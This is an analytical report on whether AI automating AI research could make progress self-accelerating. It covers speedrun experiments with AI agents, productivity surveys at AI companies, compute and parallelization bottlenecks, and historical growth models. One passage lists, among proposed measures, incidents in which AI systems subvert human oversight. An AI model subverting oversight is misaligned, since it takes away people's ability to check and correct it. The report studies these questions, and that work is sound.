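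METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants about six of their records. The contestants had spent about 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised the estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records with known hours. Both methods give roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

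The hours of work needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If doubling the speed didn't make the next 1% any harder to find, β was close to zero. Of these estimates, this is the most favourable to an explosion, but METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contestants said good ideas were getting scarcer, but their tools and intuition were improving. If they had become twice as productive while the speed doubled, β would really be one. The count of hours also leaves out most of the research that inspired some of the records, and one contestant's roughly 500 hours of background thinking.

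In the roughly 15 months since January 2025, contestants have cut training time by 57%, so efficiency at this very small scale has roughly doubled each year. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower rate for small models, 1.5 times a year, which suggests that researchers can make more progress on small models when they try to.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed one:

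1. The returns to research, λ/β. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes this exactly one.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
3. The percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If λ/β is one, each doubling of efficiency must at least double research effort, so each additional point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

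Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI wasn't yet making engineers more productive in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% a point. An average of 15% would require a nearly twelvefold gain.

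The 9% figure is probably too high for this period. People overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers also found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point. In addition, staff account for only part of research effort. If their work has a weight of one third and they become four times as productive, total effort rises by 59%, or about 3% per point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, those points would have averaged 17% each, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably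 expects this to be worth the cost, though the report doesn't show how much research this use of AI produces.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%. This table shows how it changes with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency if research effort triples every year:

| Efficiency growth a year | Estimate from | λ/β | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
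| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | Ho (2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, even 9% would be enough. If research effort has also been growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold would be above 7%. The conclusion that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how better AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress.

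Research spending provides another way to estimate that effect. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older data that a one-point increase in ECI is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. To get the effect on total research effort, they multiply this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even if the figure is 30%, that share would have to be more than half for the effect to exceed the 15% threshold, and if the figure is 15%, no share would be large enough.

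### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to Fortune (2026). However, METR warns that the amount of code is a poor guide to research productivity.

Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But only four of the 18 people Anthropic asked thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it.

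Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold gain it observed among its staff. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and doubts that Anthropic's staff are already four times as productive.

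The disagreement is about how much human work contributes to progress. Assuming the relationship has a constant exponent, if it takes a fortyfold gain to double the pace of progress, a survey answer of a fourfold gain implies a 30% speedup. If it takes a fivefold gain, the same answer implies a speedup of about 80%.

METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The website Globaia summarises the results, which cover August to October 2026:

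- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.
- About 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. This is METR's own guess, though it ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause.
- AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make very important contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

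If these figures are right, AI already speeds up AI research substantially. But the doubling in pace could be a one-time gain, and self-sustaining acceleration requires each improvement to lead to a larger one. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI's abilities may improve at an accelerating rate on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as improving algorithms, but not on most of the work that matters to the economy.

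### Agents and people on the speedrun

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure what AI can do without people. It had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days trying to improve it. It then calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement. AI is better value than people up to that budget, but not beyond it.

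GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only 50% to 60% of these gains. He called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs", though he admired GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

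People had put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun by then, so METR concludes that AI working alone had added very little. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The agents ran experiments wastefully, which accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks that a more economical setup would make the gains cheaper but not much larger.

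Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why the gains run out by comparing an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. It soon clears the lower branches, and a second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick. People are slower but can reach every branch. In one example, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and found about 20 that worked, mostly small adjustments, which together made training 11% faster. By contrast, a person working on the speedrun invented Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21% and that developers now use for some very large models.

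The software-only model treats AI researchers as equivalent to people, so running twice as many doubles research effort. In the apple-picking model, running twice as many copies may achieve almost nothing, and further progress requires a better AI. Progress can still sustain itself if each new AI finds enough new improvements to produce a successor that improves by even more. This depends on how many fairly simple improvements are left to find, which nobody knows.

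AI agents had contributed to four of the speedrun's records by April 2026, according to an earlier note by METR (2026). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's comparison with people leaves out the newest models and teams that combine people with AI, the way most laboratories work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers newer models in a related contest about optimizers, the part of a training program that adjusts the model. In 153 runs by 18 models, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap that the company measures, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect doesn't convert these results into the cost of human work, but they suggest that METR's horizons are already out of date.

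### Choosing experiments

In the most recent measurement, *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) test how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, a skill that many people expected AI to lack. They built eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, and recruited 24 experts to attempt them. The expert or model describes each experiment, and the same AI programmer always carries it out. Each gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

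Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much computing time each model and the best expert need to reach the same result. The expert needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the best models, this ratio has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Claude Opus 5.5's runs cost an average of $282, while the experts' cost $9,123.

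The quality of the models' final results has doubled roughly every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found no newly invented components, though the experts' solutions contained none either. When they hid the scoring method in four tasks, the computing-time ratio fell by about half for both models tested, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Real research usually lacks a clear score, and the tasks don't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving.

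Choosing better experiments strengthens the feedback loop because the same computers then produce more progress. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the ratio now doubles with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point is equivalent to having 15% more computing power for experiments. They add this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

A fully automated laboratory might spend 60% of its research budget on experiments and 40% on AI researchers. If one ECI point is also worth 25% more AI researchers, the total gain is 0.6 × 15% plus 0.4 × 25%, or 19%, which is above the threshold. If a third of the budget still goes to people and the rest is divided in the same proportions, the gain is only 13%, so the loop would fall short of the threshold even though AI would be doing most of the research.

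This result assumes that the eight small tasks are a good guide to research on the largest models, and that the estimated value of better AI researchers doesn't already include their choice of experiments. Laboratories are not fully automated, but the result shows that if they were, the loop could become self-sustaining under plausible parameter values.

### Data that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and release. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to research.

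| Data | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train each model since 2024, including the stages after pretraining | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether new algorithms help without larger training runs |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and year | Their weight in research effort, and how far they limit automated research |
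| Spending on running AI for research | The size of the AI workforce, and how much a better model adds to total effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A separate check on the growth of research effort |
| Trials in which researchers work with more and less capable models | The gain in research productivity per ECI point |
| Results per dollar for AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Whether AI's contributions still run out sooner than people's |
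| The share of technical advances that AI produces | AI's contribution to progress, not just to the amount of code |
| Interviews with research staff | Which parts of research AI still does badly |
| Revenue, spending on data and the cost of raising money | How far better AI pays for more computing power and data |

The trials would fill the largest gap, because the 9% estimate comes from a survey rather than an experiment of this kind. They are also among the hardest items to obtain. Many developers in METR's recent experiment refused to work without AI, and a laboratory might be just as reluctant to give some of its researchers an older model. Spending figures would be easier to collect, since every company already keeps accounts, but disclosing them would show competitors how the company does research.

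*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, including how researchers divide their time, capital's share of research spending, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human oversight. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

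## Whether compute, people and time limit automated research

In the software-only model, a laboratory that can run more AI researchers does more research. But researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and some tests have to wait for the results of earlier ones. People may also have to do part of the work. Any of these limits could stop progress from accelerating, even if AI researchers were free and unlimited.

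### Computing power for experiments

How far experiments limit research depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and the computing power used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine these two inputs in the idea production function. They then work out when progress would explode if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

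- If σ is above one, extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, and λ only has to exceed β, as in the software-only model.
- If σ is exactly one, λ times the weight of researchers' work has to exceed β. If that weight is a half, λ must be more than twice β.
- If σ is below one, the experiments put a ceiling on research effort. Progress then explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

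Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what AI companies buy. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the computation used for training. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing power per researcher.

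The baseline treats a unit of computing power as equally useful for research in every year. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the largest models have grown much larger. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore counts how many full-size experiments a company could run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its models. Each operation has become cheaper, but a full-size experiment has become more expensive, and its price has risen faster than pay. Companies have still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they can't easily replace experiments with people. This version estimates σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra research.

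The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither version is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was constant, its level makes no difference, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse in the alternative version, which is supposed to estimate the effect of the number of full-size experiments, because a constant ratio makes that number constant. The level is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

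The baseline has a weakness of its own. If it were correct, taking account of the growth in training runs should leave σ unchanged, yet σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu also recalculated the price of computing in another way, and the baseline σ dropped to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but a σ below one would put a ceiling on research effort. (The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be on either side of one.)

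Cunningham and colleagues also consider the findings inconclusive, and suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

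### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But human researchers already rely on small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models behave from tests on small ones.

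AI systems could also choose their experiments more carefully. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests are the best evidence for this reply, though AI might choose experiments less well for the largest models than it did in their small tasks.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary AI company with two imaginary ones, SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp, which have much less and much more research labour. It examines why adding labour should matter far less than taking it away. If σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power start with equal weight, ten times the labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast, while a tenth of the labour makes it 82% slower. Someone who expects little from automation on these grounds must therefore believe that research at today's companies would slow drastically if their researchers were fewer, slower or less able. This could be true, because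 companies choose how much to spend on staff and on chips, and those choices could bring them near the point where a shortage of either one hurts.

A shortage of chips would also limit new algorithms if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, these help most in large training runs. In the usual equation, AI capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which efficiency above the level of training compute has no effect:

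capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If A and T both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to a million would multiply capability by 10,000 in the usual equation, but here it does nothing until T rises too. Getting more chips may also become harder. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

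### Research tasks that AI cannot do

People may also limit research if AI can do only some of the tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones uses a task model to calculate how much. (He wrote the paper on conditions for a singularity with Aghion and Charles Jones, the Jones of the earlier sections.) In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Its research speed depends on which tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which is 0.5 in his main examples.

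Suppose the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If those tasks took a share s of the budget, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1−s)²

About a third of American research spending goes on things other than labour, so infinitely good machines would make research 2.25 times as fast. But much of this third goes on buildings, microscopes and other equipment that AI can't replace. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, research would be 1.44 times as fast. As in the earlier calculation for cognitive work, both figures include the gain from moving the budget to the tasks that remain.

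AI has a much larger effect if it also takes over tasks that people do now. The table gives the limits when machines do their tasks infinitely well.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

AI must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to speed up research tenfold, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but if it takes over 80%, they need to become only about ten times as productive. Jones applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of researchers' work has to happen outside the data centre, the geniuses can't speed up research tenfold.

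These gains are immediate, and they shrink later if ideas get harder to find. They also apply to one field at a time. Because of weak links, the whole economy would accelerate tenfold only if most fields had similar gains.

The results depend heavily on σ. Jones relies partly on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they come from differences between the people on research teams, and σ could be different between people and machines. Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much a program speeds up when only some of its parts get faster. The parts combine the way tasks do when σ is 0.5.

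Jones expects these limits to matter little in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and a lot in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of it. AI research has features of both. Its researchers work almost entirely on computers, so AI could in principle take over every human task, and computing power for experiments would then be the main limit. AI was far from taking over every task in early 2025, when the best system scored 21% on PaperBench, a test that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps. If AI took over 21% of human research tasks, the speed-up would be at most 3.6 times under Jones's formula. Current systems are much better, though replicating a paper is easier than writing a new one.

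### The time for each round of improvement

In the idea production function, a gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design a better AI, train it and put it to work before that AI can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the *generation time*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he proves that growth can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

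If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, like the doublings in hyperbolic growth. This produces a singularity even if every generation adds only the same fixed amount. If successive generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the times also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. About 80 generations fit into the first five years and about 12,000 into the first ten. Because the number is finite at every date, there is no singularity, even if each generation is a million times as capable as the one before.

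Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but if the model stays the same, it will probably soon run out of improvements. If generations eventually take a minimum time and each brings the same percentage gain, growth speeds up while research moves from human to machine speed, then becomes exponential at a much higher rate. Growth later levels off as AI approaches whatever limit applies.

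A minimum time per generation can prevent a singularity while preserving most of the acceleration. If each generation doubles efficiency in the earlier laboratory, with λ at one and β at 0.5, the first ten doublings take 26 months without a minimum. With a minimum of two months per generation, they take about 33 months, compared with 80 months at the original pace.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a model with a delay between improving an AI and getting the benefit in research. In the model, R measures how much an improvement helps later research relative to how much harder further progress has become. If R is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones. But however much research a laboratory does, the extra progress can grow at most R-fold per development cycle, or 2.25-fold a year if R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months.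 As ideas get harder to find, R can fall below one again and end the acceleration. Burtsev also finds that improvements that spread between laboratories can sustain an acceleration that no laboratory could alone.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Even with no delays, growth can be faster than exponential and stay finite, like that of the robot population in the first section. Ord's main example is

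dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, but slowly. If A starts at 2, time is in years and the logarithm is natural, A is squared every 0.69 years. The table compares this with hyperbolic growth, which starts at the same rate but has a growth rate proportional to A itself.

| Years | A when the growth rate is log A | A when the growth rate is proportional to A |
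|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.69 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 1.39 | 16 | 51 |
| 2.08 | 256 | infinite since 1.44 |
| 2.77 | 65,536 | |
| 3.47 | 4.3 billion | |

Growth of this kind could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Ord admits that this is a narrow possibility in continuous equations, because even a small tendency for ideas to get harder to find would prevent it. But such growth is the normal result when improvement comes in generations of fixed length. For example, if each generation adds the square of A, then A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The same rule would produce a singularity in a continuous equation.

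Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on what happens at levels that AI has not yet reached. For example, growth in some measure of AI of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after wouldn't show that one was coming. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

His argument is a stronger objection to claims about a singularity than to forecasts of very fast progress. Even in the table's case without a singularity, A grows by a factor of more than 30,000 in under three years.

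### Dividing research among many researchers

A firm can double its output by building a second factory, but doing the same research twice produces nothing new. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models only partly account for this difference. They allow for duplicated effort by setting λ below one, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

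He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Suppose 100 engineers need a year to double its productivity, and λ is a half. The idea production function then implies that about 280 billion engineers could double it in ten minutes. But they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could do this in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the factory might let them run many of the tests at once.

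Trammell calls anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time *parallelization technology*. In his model, research effort equals the supply of researchers or the number this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. He thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could change this. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

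AI research is hard to split into parallel work for two reasons. The computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but can't always make each run shorter. And a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

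AI researchers also have advantages over people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than a human team. Running fewer but faster or more intelligent researchers would also avoid some coordination problems.

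Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. His argument mostly weakens the method of predicting one from past values of λ/β. If efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, his model also rules out an explosion with fixed inputs. If efficiency has grown faster, the outcome depends on parallelization technology as well, and hardly anyone has measured how quickly this technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

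### Narrow accelerations and growth spurts

Progress could also accelerate in only some of AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most jobs require. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the feedback loop to continue. Broad capabilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

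Suppose the next doubling of efficiency makes AI 20% better at ordinary work, the one after that 10% better, then 5% and so on. The doublings could come faster and faster, but AI would never become more than about 46% better at ordinary work.

The acceleration could also be brief, if AI speeds up only one part of training. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that training can't do without, with efficiencies A1 and A2. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A is given by

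1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI improves A2 but not A1. The table shows how overall efficiency rises from a starting value of one as A2 keeps doubling.

| Doublings of A2 | Overall efficiency if A2's process is half of the initial cost | Overall efficiency if it is 90% of the initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 |

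In the right-hand column, the first few doublings improve overall efficiency almost as much as they would if the other process cost nothing. A laboratory could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. But the unimproved process soon makes up most of the cost, so further progress on A2 barely improves overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, its efficiency can at most double. AI is expected to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where checking takes far more.

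The acceleration would continue only if AI also started improving the slow process. This could happen as a by-product of narrow progress. An AI working only to raise its scores on technical tests might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery could make it better at much broader work.

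## What history, market prices and forecasts indicate

Most of the parameter values in the models discussed so far come from data on the past few decades. Records of world population and output go back thousands of years, and growth has sped up enormously over that time. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains this with a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas allow the world to support more people. Some economists think AI could bring that loop back.

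### More people, more ideas

Kremer starts from Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows whenever income rises above a certain level, until crowding on the land brings income back down. Better technology therefore ends up raising population rather than income per person. Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can eventually use the invention, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. In the idea production function, this means that λ is one, β is zero, and research effort is the whole population.

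If land receives a third of income, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, so the population's growth rate also doubles, which makes growth hyperbolic. Some of Kremer's data, which run from one million BC to 1990, are below.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
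| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

In Kremer's best-fitting line, each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to annual population growth. The line explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gives more weight to longer periods.

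The same pattern could appear if technology had sped up for reasons unrelated to population. To rule this out, Kremer compares regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If population drives invention, larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by area. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. The probability that the five regions would match their order by area by chance is 1 in 120.

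Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also fits the population estimates poorly. It matches the Old World's population density only if growth responds to population about six times as strongly as in Kremer's own line. Even then, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

### One curve or several steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In his model, world output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era. In the industrial era, the doubling time falls gradually towards 6.3 years. If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, output will double every one to three weeks.

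Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola, but it also has more parameters to adjust. The population record gives his view some support, since growth averaged 0.04% a year in the first thousand years AD, far below the rate of 1000 BC, although there were more than three times as many people. Plagues and wars could also explain the slowdown. The forecast of much faster industrial growth has not come true so far, since world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

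Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returns to a single accelerating curve and adds random shocks with lasting effects. He fits it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. To test the model, he fits it only to the data before a given date and compares the next value with the range it predicts. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted range, so the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the model's predictions.

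Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to population in 1960, and chose a Friday the 13th for the end of the world, presumably as a joke. The curves give very different dates:

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster's hyperbola for population | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbola for output | Infinite output in 2004 |
| Hanson's growth modes, preferred version | Next jump in 1976 or 1996 |
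| Hanson's growth modes, alternative version | Next jump in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| Roodman's curve with random shocks | Infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years |

According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, the model gives a 50% chance that world growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. Roodman's 16-year margin doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

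The world economy is already growing more slowly than the forecast implies. Roodman also draws a smooth curve in which world output reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. On a curve of that shape, the annual growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which gives 8.5% for 2026. World growth in recent years has been around 3%.

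Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, partly because people take time to adopt inventions. He reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, output in his simulation shoots up and then crashes.

### How much the ancient data can show

These three pieces of evidence are not independent, because they all rely heavily on the same 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Nobody has records of world output in 10,000 BC, so Roodman multiplies an estimated four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Hanson's output series also comes from population estimates.

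The history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* calls estimates of ancient population "deeply fraught", though it says historians generally agree that population rose more or less continuously after farming began. In the online debate *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant who has modeled the data admits that the data are too poor for sophisticated mathematics to be clearly better than verbal argument.

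Kremer replies that random errors would hide the pattern he found. If a population estimate is too low, growth in the following period looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. Early growth must also have been slow, because five million people growing at 1% a year would have become 100 billion within a thousand years. Growth therefore certainly accelerated, but the data can't show whether it did so smoothly or in steps. This matters for forecasting because, if growth accelerates in steps, the growth rate just before a jump is little help in predicting it.

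### The broken loop

At today's population of just over eight billion, Kremer's line predicts population growth of about 4.3% a year. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, mainly because people in richer societies have fewer children.

Kremer expected this. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to higher income, so income per person rises as technology speeds up. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children and population growth falls. More output then no longer leads to more people, and therefore more inventors, as it used to.

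In his 2021 report, Davidson argues that the same theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. While higher output led to a larger population, and a larger population to higher output, growth could accelerate even if ideas got harder to find. Without that link, steady growth in research effort produces only steady growth in technology. AI could restore the link, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI workers on them. AI workers also don't take 20 years to raise, and their number can keep growing even if people want smaller families.

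But another person can learn to do almost any job, so a larger population supplied more of every kind of labour, including the kinds whose scarcity would otherwise have limited output. AI workers would fully restore the old feedback loop only if they could also learn almost any job.

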